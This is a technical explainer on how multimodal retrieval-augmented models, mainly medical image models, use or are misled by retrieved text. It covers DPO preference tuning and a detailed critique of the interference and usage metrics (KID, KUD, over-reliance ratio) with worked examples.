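# Preference Tuning for Using and Resisting Retrieved Knowledge in Multimodal Models

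## Retrieval for image-and-text models, and training on preference pairs

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. For example, given a chest X-ray and asked whether the lungs are clear, it generates an answer piece by piece. Without retrieval, it can use only the X-ray, the question, and what is stored in its numerical weights, which were fixed by training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program searches a collection for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers.

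Retrieved text can help or hurt a model's answers. The model may stay wrong even when the text contains the correct answer, or it may abandon a correct answer because the text suggests a different one. Preference tuning is one way to train against both failures. Developers collect pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjust the model's weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Most of the direct evidence on the method comes from medical image models with about 7 billion parameters, so a medical question is a natural example.

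### From X-ray to answer

In *RULE* (2024), Xia, Zhu and colleagues ask a medical vision-language model questions such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?", each with a chest X-ray. Their system first runs the X-ray through an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers). A text encoder has already turned every report in an archive of past examinations into a vector in the same space, so the system can compare the image with each report directly. It ranks the reports by the cosine of the angle between each report's vector and the image's, and keeps the top k.

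The comparison means something only because of how the encoders learned. The recipe is that of CLIP, a 2021 method for matching pictures with captions. Take N images with their N reports, and let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between image i and report j. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{img} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(S_{ij})}$$

averaged with the mirror-image expression that starts from the reports. The fraction approaches one when an image lies much closer to its own report than to anyone else's. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, describe the same arrangement for multimodal retrieval generally: one encoder for each kind of material, a shared space in which to search, and a generator that writes its response from the query and whatever the search returned.

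Next the program assembles the prompt. In *RULE*, the instruction includes the sentence "Please answer the question based on the image and report". The question, the retrieved report and the X-ray follow the instruction. The model takes all of this as a single input and generates "yes" or "no".

The retrieved report comes from a different examination. The search picked it because its text matches the general look of the new X-ray. Even if the report is accurate for its own patient, it can be wrong about this one, since two chests may look much alike but differ in the small nodule that the question concerns. Only the text of the report enters the prompt. *TemMed-Bench* (2025) describes reports as a common source for such text-only retrieval in medicine, and explores returning the old images as well.

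*HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) searches both reports, which record the findings of one examination, and documents, which state general knowledge. The documents include research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a graph of medical terms. Reports and documents need different searches. An X-ray makes a poor query for a clinical guideline, because the guideline describes no particular image, so a trained model uses the image and the question to write separate text queries for each collection of documents.

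Chen and colleagues print one case that includes both a retrieved report and a retrieved document. The question is "is there a mass?", and the X-ray does show one. The report, written after an operation, records no abnormalities, so it supports the wrong answer. The document explains that a chest X-ray may reveal a mass in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. It supports neither answer and is useful only if the model can connect it with the image. The prompt reflects this difference by instructing the model to answer from the documents and to treat the diagnostic content of the reports as material for "reference and comparison".

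### What the weights hold, and why anyone adds to it

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. The paper distinguished a model's parametric memory, its weights, from a non-parametric memory, which in its system was a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It is hard to revise or add to the facts stored in weights, or to trace an answer to its source, and models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. An index's owner can replace it when facts change, and a reader can inspect the passage behind an answer.

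Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its trained weights without retrieved material. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which the model acquires during pre-training, from contextual knowledge, which comes from the text it is given when it answers. The term is slightly broader for image models. Without retrieval, the model still has the X-ray, so its answer depends on how well it has learned to interpret images as well as on the medical facts stored in its weights. When a misleading report overturns a correct answer, it may have displaced a stored fact or a sound interpretation of the image, and the change of answer alone does not show which.

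Retrieval is also useful in medicine. *A Survey on Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mei, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that general models often lack depth in specialised fields. *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with training them on more medical data. High-quality labelled data are scarce, and the images a model receives in use often differ from those it trained on. Retrieval alone avoids both problems, but adding preference tuning weakens this argument somewhat, because preference tuning is itself further training and needs questions with known answers.

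*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval also requires storage and extra computation at answering time, and proposes distilling retrieved information into a trained memory that needs no live search.

### Four possible outcomes

If a model answers the same question twice, once without retrieved text and once with it, each answer can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

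| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without retrieval** | The correct answer survives | Interference failure |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | Retrieval repairs the error | Usage failure |

Suppose an X-ray shows no nodule. In an interference failure, the model answers "no" on its own but switches to "yes" when the search retrieves a report on a similar-looking chest that did have a nodule. In a usage failure, the model answers "yes" on its own and keeps that answer even when the search retrieves a passage explaining how to tell a nodule from a blood vessel pointing at the viewer. Chen and colleagues measure how often each failure occurs and call the rates "Knowledge Interference Disalignment" and "Knowledge Usage Disalignment".

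Either failure is easy to eliminate if the other doesn't matter. A model that ignored all retrieved text would never suffer interference, but every question it missed on its own would become a usage failure. If it always copied the text instead, it would use correct information but also repeat every error. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of text-only language models, likewise concludes that blind adherence to the context and exclusive trust in parametric knowledge can both do harm. Developers want a model's reliance on retrieved text to vary with the quality of the evidence, which is much harder to train than a general tendency to trust or ignore the text.

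The term "usage failure" also covers some failures that the answering model did not cause. If the search returned nothing relevant, the model had nothing to use, and it is the retriever that needs fixing.

### From correct answers to preference pairs

The simplest training remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take prompts with known correct answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the whole prompt (image, question and any retrieved text), $y$ is the correct answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. Raising the probability of the correct "no" from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.11.

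Unlike SFT, training on preference pairs uses the specific mistake the model made. Each pair attaches a preferred answer, $y_w$, and a dispreferred answer, $y_l$, to a prompt. For the interference failure above, $y_w$ is "no" and $y_l$ is the "yes" that the model gave after the misleading report entered its prompt. *RULE*, *MMed-RAG* and *HeteroRAG* all find such pairs by comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval. The contrast adds less when answers are one word long, because raising the probability of "no" already tends to lower that of "yes". It adds more when the answer is a paragraph, which can be wrong in many ways.

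The usual loss for such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO keeps the penalty but needs no separate reward model.

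The starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{ref}$: a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood after SFT. For any reward r(x, y), the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

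$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So an answer's reward measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, up to a constant for each prompt.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. As long as both answers belong to the same prompt, it cancels in the subtraction. What remains depends on one number for each answer, its log-ratio, which compares the model in training with the reference model:

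$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in the training set. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the formula constrains drift implicitly, through the reference model. It has no explicit penalty for drift.

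For example, let β be 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use. Suppose that partway through training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the dispreferred answer has a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable as under the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

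For comparison, the two models are identical when training begins, so the margin is zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss would be 0.974.

Each training step pushes $y_w$ up and $y_l$ down by an amount that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight on a pair is β times the sigmoid of the negative margin. That sigmoid is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 in the worked example and 0.622 in the reversed one, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to make the loss small. With β at 0.5, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, leaving little pressure to move further.

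*RULE* and *HeteroRAG* both apply this loss using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes the existing weights and trains only small matrices, whose products are added to those weights.

### Why medical images

Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. Medical imaging became the main test bed largely because hospitals and publishers had already produced the data the method needs. Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *M3Retrieve* that medical records often combine images with text. A radiology archive holds images with expert descriptions attached. Chen and colleagues used public sources to assemble about 1.1 million image–report pairs in radiology, 112,000 in ophthalmology and 1.5 million in pathology.

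Some of these reports can serve as the collection to search, and others can supply questions with known answers. For *RULE*, Xia and colleagues gave reports to GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, and had it write yes/no questions with answers. GPT-4 then checked its own output, and people removed questions that had obvious faults or depended on several images or the patient's history. The researchers chose the yes/no format partly because it makes errors from over-reliance on retrieved text easier to analyse than open-ended answers would. But on a balanced set of yes/no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, so some switches from a right answer to a wrong one may have more to do with guessing than with the report.

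## How usage and interference failures are measured

Researchers measure the two failures by counting the questions with each of four outcomes. The counts are $n_{RR}$, $n_{RW}$, $n_{WR}$ and $n_{WW}$, where the first letter shows whether the model's answer without retrieval is right (R) or wrong (W), and the second letter shows the same for its answer with retrieval. For example, $n_{RW}$ is the number of questions that the model gets right without retrieval and wrong with it.

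Most published metrics are fractions built from these counts and differ mainly in the denominator. The same set of answers can yield an interference figure of 15% or 37%, depending on whether the researcher divides by the number of initially correct answers or the number of final errors.

### KID, KUD and accuracy

Chen and colleagues divide by the starting point. Their Knowledge Interference Disalignment (KID) takes the questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval and gives the share that it gets wrong once retrieved text enters the prompt. Their Knowledge Usage Disalignment (KUD) takes the questions that the model misses without retrieval and gives the share that it still misses with it:

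$$\text{KID} = \frac{n_{RW}}{n_{RR}+n_{RW}} \qquad\qquad \text{KUD} = \frac{n_{WW}}{n_{WR}+n_{WW}}$$

Lower is better for both. The quantity 1 − KUD is the share of the model's original errors that retrieval repairs.

Since every question belongs to exactly one of the two denominators, the rates determine accuracy. Let A be the model's accuracy without retrieval. With retrieval, its right answers are the ones it already had and kept, plus the ones that retrieval repaired:

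$$A_{ret} = A(1-\text{KID}) + (1-A)(1-\text{KUD})$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with A = 70%, KID = 15% and KUD = 60%. Without retrieval, it gets 700 right and 300 wrong. With retrieval, it gets 105 of those 700 wrong and 120 of those 300 right, so its accuracy is 71.5% (715 right answers). The net gain is 15 questions, although retrieval changed the outcome on 225.

If training then lowers KID to 5% but raises KUD to 70%, the model loses only 35 right answers and corrects 90 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 75.5%, even though the model uses helpful evidence less often than before. KID is computed over 700 questions and KUD over 300, so a percentage point of KID is worth seven questions and a point of KUD only three. A rise in accuracy after training is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to use what it retrieves, because accuracy can also rise when the model changes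 its answers less often.

The identity requires each answer to be scored as right or wrong, and it can be used to check published numbers. For satellite images, *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) reports 1 − KUD as a "correction rate" of 44.68% and KID as a "degradation rate" of 24.75%. Combined with the accuracy of 68.90% without retrieval, these rates give the reported 65.74% accuracy with retrieval.

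### When retrieval pays

Retrieval raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, that is, if (1 − A)(1 − KUD) is greater than A × KID. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\text{KID} < \frac{1-A}{A}\,(1-\text{KUD})$$

The fraction on the right shrinks quickly as A rises. At A = 90%, the model answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly. If KUD is 60%, retrieval corrects 40 of the 100 errors. To improve accuracy overall, it must therefore spoil fewer than 40 of the 900 correct answers, which means a KID below about 4.4%. With KUD held at 60%, the limit on KID changes with A as follows.

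| Accuracy without retrieval | KID must stay below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% |
| 70% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |

Holding KUD fixed probably favors the stronger models, because the questions that a model with 90% accuracy still misses are likely to be hard. If retrieval corrects only 20 of the 100 missed questions instead of 40, the interference limit drops to 2.2%. Retrieval can therefore lower a stronger model's overall accuracy at an interference rate that was tolerable for a weaker one.

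### RULE's over-reliance ratio

Xia and colleagues, in *RULE*, divide by the end point instead. Their over-reliance ratio is the share of all wrong answers given with retrieval that were right without it:

$$\text{Over-reliance ratio} = \frac{n_{RW}}{n_{RW}+n_{WW}} = \frac{A\cdot\text{KID}}{A\cdot\text{KID}+(1-A)\cdot\text{KUD}}$$

In the first example above, the model makes 285 errors with retrieval. It answered 105 of those questions correctly without retrieval, so the ratio is 36.8%. The table below adds the second example and a third in which the model reaches the same 75.5% purely by using evidence better.

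| Out of 1,000 questions, 700 right without retrieval | KID 15%, KUD 60% | KID 5%, KUD 70% | KID 15%, KUD 46.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 105 | 35 | 105 |
| Errors repaired | 120 | 90 | 160 |
| Errors that remain | 180 | 210 | 140 |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 71.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Over-reliance ratio | 36.8% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

In the last column, the ratio rises from 36.8% to 42.9% even though interference is unchanged and the model has improved, because the denominator includes fewer other errors. Conversely, a model could lower its ratio by repairing fewer of its original errors.

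*RULE* reports the ratio for LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, before any preference tuning. It was 47.42% on IU-Xray and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR, which both contain chest X-rays, and 47.44% on Harvard-FairVLMed, which contains images of the back of the eye. Xia and colleagues conclude that over-reliance on retrieved text causes roughly half of the model's errors.

*RULE* reports the model's accuracy with and without plain retrieval in a separate experiment, but it does not report KID or KUD. If both experiments used the same retrieval setting, which the paper does not state, the formulas above give both rates.

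| Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Over-reliance ratio | Implied KID | Implied KUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.47% | 77.15% | 47.42% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.03% | 66.21% | 47.44% | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.79% | 67.35% | 58.69% | 25.3% | 55.7% |

The over-reliance ratio is almost identical on IU-Xray and Harvard-FairVLMed, but the model lost about one in seven of its right answers on IU-Xray and about one in four on Harvard-FairVLMed's eye images. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because the model also made many more other errors on the eye images.

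Harvard-FairVLMed and MIMIC-CXR have the same implied KID of about 25%, but retrieval raised accuracy by three points on Harvard-FairVLMed's eye images and lowered it by more than eight on MIMIC-CXR. The break-even condition explains the difference. The model was often wrong on the eye images without retrieval, so KID could reach 30% before retrieval did net harm. The limit for MIMIC-CXR was 14%.

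### Two readings of 43.31%

In *MMed-RAG*, Xia and colleagues report an interference figure of 43.31% for LLaVA-Med-1.5 on Harvard-FairVLMed, but describe it in two incompatible ways. They first describe it as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after retrieval, which would make it a KID. They later call it the "over-reliance rate" and describe it as "the proportion of errors affected by RAG interference", which would make it the same measure as *RULE*'s ratio.

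The difference is large. The model's accuracy without retrieval on this dataset was 63.03%, or about 630 right answers and 370 errors per 1,000 questions. If 43.31% is a share of correct answers, retrieval made 273 of those 630 answers wrong. To match its original accuracy, the model would have had to correct 273 of its 370 errors, or 74%. Correcting all 370 would have raised its accuracy to only 72.7%.

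The 43.31% figure is much less dramatic if it is a share of errors. Converting it to a number of spoiled answers requires the accuracy with retrieval, for which *RULE*'s 66.21%, for the same model and dataset, can be substituted. That accuracy leaves 338 errors, and 43.31% of them is 146 spoiled answers. The implied KID is then 23.2% and the implied KUD 51.8%, both close to the values implied by *RULE*.

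If the 43.31% figure were instead a share of correct answers, the model would have had to correct 82% of its errors to reach 66.21% accuracy, far more than the 52% that *RULE*'s numbers imply. The figure is therefore more likely a share of errors, though this isn't certain because the two papers used different retrievers. Quoting it as the probability that retrieval turns a right answer wrong may overstate that probability by nearly a factor of two.

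### Measuring image neglect

A model can also get the right answer by copying it from the retrieved text without using the image. The four counts can't reveal this because the answer is correct. To test for it, researchers replace the image with an irrelevant one but keep the question and the text retrieved for the original image. If the model still gives the correct answer for the original image, that answer presumably came from the text.

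Chen and colleagues' third rate, Modality Disalignment (MD), covers the questions that the model misses when it sees the irrelevant image and has no retrieved text. MD is the share of those questions that the model gets right once the text is added. It excludes questions that the model can answer without the proper image, for instance because the wording gives the answer away.

*MMed-RAG*'s copy-reference rate has the same structure as *HeteroRAG*'s but uses a different kind of replacement image. *MMed-RAG* replaces the original with a very noisy image whose correct answer differs from the original's. *HeteroRAG* uses a clean image, the least similar one of the same type in the training data. The two rates are hard to compare because relying on a written report in the prompt is more defensible when the image is only noise than when it is a clear X-ray of another patient.

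*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines a visual reliance score as a model's accuracy with the real image minus its accuracy with a shuffled one. Its "blank drop" uses a blank image in place of the shuffled one. These scores can be used to test whether a model needs the image at all, but because they are differences between averages, questions on which the image helps can cancel out questions on which it hurts. The paper therefore also counts the questions that the model gets wrong with the real image and right with a shuffled one.

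### The untrained baselines

*MMed-RAG* reports its two rates for four models on Harvard-FairVLMed. The accuracies without retrieval come from another part of the same paper.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Copy-reference rate | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 63.03% | 55.08% | 43.31% |
| Med-Flamingo | 42.06% | 60.17% | 33.74% |
| miniGPT-Med | 66.73% | 56.75% | 46.06% |
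| GPT-4o | 61.50% | 12.54% | 24.80% |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the table is best read as showing the problem that preference tuning was meant to solve. The three medical models copied from the text in more than half of the test cases. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, did so in about one in eight.

Med-Flamingo has a lower over-reliance rate than the other two medical models, but this may reflect its poor accuracy. Without retrieval, it answered only 42% of these yes/no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. If the rate is a share of errors, a model that makes many errors on its own will tend to have a lower rate.

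GPT-4o is the more interesting case because its accuracy without retrieval was close to that of LLaVA-Med-1.5. Xia and colleagues suggest that it had better training in visual perception, and perhaps some preference optimization already. That may be right, but a model that made less use of retrieved text would also have low copy-reference and over-reliance rates. The paper does not report KUD, which would help distinguish these explanations because a model that did not use the text would still make nearly all its original errors.

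### Newer measurements

Later studies cover more recent models but mostly report the net effect of retrieval, the difference between $A_{ret}$ and A. In *PetQA* (2026), a benchmark of veterinary questions, retrieval improved factual accuracy for 8 of 11 models on the questions with images. The largest drop was 0.033, for Gemma-3-12B. The paper shows one case where a retrieved passage corrected a misdiagnosis and another where an irrelevant passage led a model to disregard the image and answer wrongly. Because the average combines both kinds of case, readers can't tell from it how many there were of each.

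In a preliminary study for *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026), models that searched a graph of medical images and facts consistently did worse than the same models without the graph. The paper suggests this happened because the graph often lacked the knowledge that the question required, and because the search returned irrelevant material that interfered with the answer. The first problem would keep KUD high, and the second would raise KID.

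*CrossModalQA* (2026) similarly tested multimodal retrieval systems on questions spanning several articles and images, and all of them scored below GPT-4o using only its parametric knowledge. Because this compares whole systems with a single model, it is even harder to tell which failure was responsible.

*When RAG Hurts* (2026) examines individual answers and reports that its remedy corrects up to 74.68% of the failures that retrieval causes. This percentage uses yet another denominator, the number of interference failures. A remedy could correct three quarters of them and still do damage elsewhere, for example by undoing some of the repairs that retrieval made.

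### When the search is at fault

KUD depends on the search as well as the model, because a usage failure can result from poor retrieval. Suppose the search finds adequate evidence for only half of the questions that a model missed. Lucky guesses aside, a model that used the evidence perfectly would still have a KUD of 50%. A model with a KUD of 60% would fail on one in five of the questions with adequate evidence. If the search had found adequate evidence for every question, the same KUD would mean that the model failed on three in five.

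The share of unhelpful searches is often high. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), most of the retrievers tested on clinical questions outside standard guidelines ranked the right document first less than half the time. Retrievers also differ greatly. In radiology, Chen and colleagues' own retriever placed the matching report among its first five results 79.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for one they trained on *RULE*'s data. The same model could therefore have quite different KUDs with the two retrievers.

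Chen and colleagues also had Lingshu-32B, a larger medical model, categorize the errors their system still made after training. They gave it each wrong answer with the retrieved text and the correct answer. On average over three datasets, the retrieved text lacked the necessary evidence in 28.96% of the errors. The figure was 19.57% for the radiology questions and 44.09% for Quilt-VQA, a set of pathology questions taken from teaching videos. In another 63.36% of the errors, the text and the image were both sufficient, but the system either failed to combine them or was misled.

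These labels come from a model, so some may be wrong. Lingshu-32B agreed with medical researchers 83.6% of the time on the related task of judging whether documents support an answer. But if the labels are even roughly right, a substantial share of the apparent failures to use evidence happened because the evidence was never retrieved.

KID also depends on the search, because a model can lose a right answer to misleading text only if the search returns some. If 10% of searches return misleading text and the model follows it in 90% of those cases, KID is 9%. If 60% of searches return misleading text and the model follows it in 15% of those cases, KID is still 9%, although this model is far harder to mislead.

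In *MedMeta* (2026), a text-only benchmark on summarising medical studies, Gemini Flash 2.5 and o4-mini did about as well with ordinary retrieval as with the correct sources supplied. But every model tested failed to reject false evidence when given it. A low KID on ordinary searches is therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle false evidence.

### Denominators that move

Training changes which questions a model can answer without retrieval, so it also changes the denominators of both rates. KID can therefore improve even if the model's answers with retrieval stay the same.

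A hypothetical model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval makes 90 of those answers wrong and leaves 240 of the 400 errors uncorrected, so KID is 15%, KUD is 60% and accuracy with retrieval is 67%. Training then makes the model forget 100 of the 600 correct answers, including 60 of the 90 that retrieval made wrong, but its answers with retrieval stay the same. KID is now 30 out of 500, or 6%, while KUD is 300 out of 500, still 60%, and accuracy with retrieval is still 67%. Measured interference has fallen by more than half only because the model became less accurate without retrieval.

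The results for *HeteroRAG* are somewhat reassuring on this point. With retrieval switched off, its trained model scored 74.33%, 80.58% and 49.85% on three datasets, compared with 74.92%, 80.83% and 49.27% for Lingshu-7B, the model it was trained from. The denominators of the failure rates therefore barely changed in size, although the questions in them may have changed.

The same problem arises when researchers compare different models. Two recent studies of conflicting evidence address it by first testing each model without that evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps only the questions each model answers correctly in this first test, partly because one older benchmark treats GPT-4's past answers as what a model "remembers", and newer models may answer differently. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) likewise keeps only facts its models can recall. This filtering makes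 each model's result meaningful, but a stronger model may keep harder questions, where its knowledge is less reliable, and so face a harder test.

For a before-and-after comparison, it is better to sort the questions into the two groups once, using the untrained model, and report all four counts. Averaging rates over datasets is also risky, because the accuracy identity holds for each dataset separately but not, in general, for the averaged rates. Chen and colleagues report their three rates as averages over three datasets.

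The choice of denominator can make a severe problem look mild. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of text-only search, replaced a keyword retriever with newer ones and examined the questions for which the new retriever no longer found a relevant passage. With one new retriever, there were 143 such questions, and the model's answer went from right to wrong on 24 of them, or 16.8%. But the model had already answered the other 119 incorrectly with the keyword retriever, so the failure rate among questions it had previously answered correctly was 100%.

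### Lucky flips

On a yes/no question, any change of answer either corrects an error or introduces one. Suppose irrelevant retrieved text makes the model switch its answer on a random 20% of questions. KID will be 20% and KUD 80%, so the model will seem to have used evidence to correct a fifth of its errors, even though the text contained no relevant evidence. With four answer options, random switching would correct only a third of the wrong answers it changed, and KUD would be about 93%.

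KID and KUD add up to 100% when switching on yes/no questions is purely random. The rates implied by *RULE* add up to between 63% and 81%, so its model was not switching purely at random. This doesn't prove that the model used the information in the reports, because models often have less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and low-confidence answers are easier to change, even with irrelevant text.

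Image-neglect rates have the same weakness. If the model answers a yes/no question wrongly when shown an irrelevant image, any change in its answer after the retrieved text is added counts as copying.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures how far a vision-language model relies on a misleading cue by editing the image so that the cue suggests the wrong answer, then subtracting the error rate under a matched edit that does not mislead. For example, the misleading edit adds a sentence denying that an object is present, and the control edit adds one saying that it is. The same subtraction would help measure interference from retrieved reports. If a misleading report overturned 15% of right answers and an irrelevant report of the same length overturned 6%, about nine percentage points would be due to what the misleading report said.

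The correction can be sizeable. In *RAGFlip*, 1.3% to 7.2% of answers went from right to wrong in the control samples, compared with 15.2% to 21.2% where the new retriever had lost the relevant passage. Confidence intervals matter when counts are small, and *RAGFlip* reports them for its retrieval results. *HeteroRAG* tests on 343 Quilt-VQA questions, of which Lingshu-7B answers about 169 correctly without retrieval. A KID of 15% on 169 questions has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, so a fall from 15% to 11% on that dataset alone could easily be chance.

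## Why models lean on retrieved text or leave it unused

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why retrieval can make a correct answer wrong or fail to correct a wrong one. Retrieved text may draw the model's attention away from the image, or it may conflict with what the model learned in training. The model may miss the useful passage in a long prompt. It may also treat the same evidence differently depending on whether it is given as text or as an image.

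The evidence for these causes is uneven. Several papers show heatmaps in which a model attends to the background of a photo while giving a wrong answer. A heatmap of one example illustrates an explanation but doesn't establish it, since the answer could be wrong for another reason. It is much more informative to change one thing, such as the attention or the number of passages, and check whether the answer changes.

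### Competition between text and image

A vision-language model splits its input into tokens, which are word fragments or small patches of the image. To generate each piece of an answer, it repeatedly takes weighted averages of information from the earlier tokens. These weights, known as attention, always add up to one, so text and image compete for them. If $e_i$ is the raw score that the model gives to token i, the image's share of the attention is

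$$M = \frac{V}{V+T}, \qquad V=\sum_{i \in \text{image}} \exp(e_i), \quad T=\sum_{j \in \text{text}} \exp(e_j)$$

Every retrieved token adds to T, so some fall in M follows from arithmetic alone. *When RAG Hurts* reports that on OK-VQA, a set of photo questions that require outside knowledge, relevant retrieved text reduced the image's share by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model.

Jung and Wang also measure how sharply the model focuses within the image. Their sharpness score is 1 if all attention to the image falls on a single patch and 0 if it is spread evenly across patches. Retrieval lowered both sharpness and the image's share of attention. The drop in sharpness is more telling because a longer prompt doesn't by itself spread out attention within the image.

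However, Jung and Wang found no statistically significant difference in either measure between the answers that retrieval made wrong and those that were right with retrieval. They conclude that the model barely uses the image in both cases and that many of its right answers are lucky. The result could also mean that lost attention is only weakly related to which answers are wrong.

Their measurements also cover only the moment before the first generated token. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) tracks how attention shifts between image and text as the model generates its answer. This matters more for a paragraph-length answer than for a "yes" or "no".

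*When RAG Hurts* tests this explanation with its remedy, MAD-RAG. In the paper's standard prompt, the question comes before the retrieved text. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the question without the text. MAD-RAG repeats the question after the text, then averages the information the two copies draw from earlier tokens. The first copy can draw on the image but not the text, so averaging restores some of the image's influence.

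On OK-VQA, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model, from 65.46% to 70.22%. But repeating the question without averaging gave 69.65%, so the direct change to attention added only 0.57 of the 4.76 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer general model, repeating the question added 0.05 points and averaging added 1.06. Attention therefore affects the answers, but changing it directly added about one point at most in this experiment.

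### BAIR on three kinds of image

Jung and Wang propose a more elaborate correction, Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery (BAIR). The model first processes the image and question without retrieved text, and BAIR records the image's share of attention and its sharpness. Once the text is in the prompt, BAIR rescales the image's scores until the sharpness matches the recorded value. It then computes the constant that would restore the recorded share, $M_{target}$, if added to every image score:

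$$\alpha = \log\frac{M_{target}}{1-M_{target}} + \log T - \log V$$

Suppose the image's share was 40% without retrieval and is 20% with retrieval after the rescaling. V is then a quarter of T, and α is log(0.667) + log(4) = 0.98. Adding 0.98 to every image score would bring the share back to 40%. A separate setting controls how far BAIR moves the scores towards this target. In a test on chest X-rays, moving them halfway worked best.

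A second component adjusts the scores of tokens in the retrieved text. If tokens in the first or last fifth score above the text's average, BAIR lowers the scores at that end, with a penalty that fades to zero at the middle. BAIR makes all these adjustments once, before the first token of the answer, and does not change the model's weights.

The experiments cover three domains. For chest X-rays (IU-Chest), the model receives five reports, with the patient's own in the middle, and lists the main findings. For satellite images (NWPU), it receives one correct Wikipedia paragraph and four distractors, and identifies the type of scene. For photos of people at work (FACET), it receives a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the profession and writes a short story about the person. The score depends on whether the story's pronouns match the person's labeled gender.

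In the table below, the correction rate is again 1 − KUD and the degradation rate is KID. For the X-rays, these equivalences are only approximate because answers can earn partial credit. The arrows show the change from plain retrieval to retrieval with BAIR.

| Model and data | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Correction rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, X-rays | 63.8% | 66.3% → 68.3% | 28.0% → 24.3% | 13.6% → 8.4% |
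| CheXagent-8B, X-rays | 65.5% | 64.6% → 66.2% | 15.9% → 12.4% | 10.4% → 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, people | 84.9% | 84.3% → 88.6% | 26.6% → 50.3% | 5.4% → 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, people | 90.2% | 90.9% → 91.0% | 31.1% → 31.0% | 2.6% → 2.5% |
| SkySenseGPT-7B, satellite | 68.9% | 65.7% → 66.3% | 44.7% → 44.0% | 24.8% → 23.6% |
| EarthDial, satellite | 93.1% | 91.3% → 91.7% | 60.8% → 59.7% | 6.5% → 5.9% |

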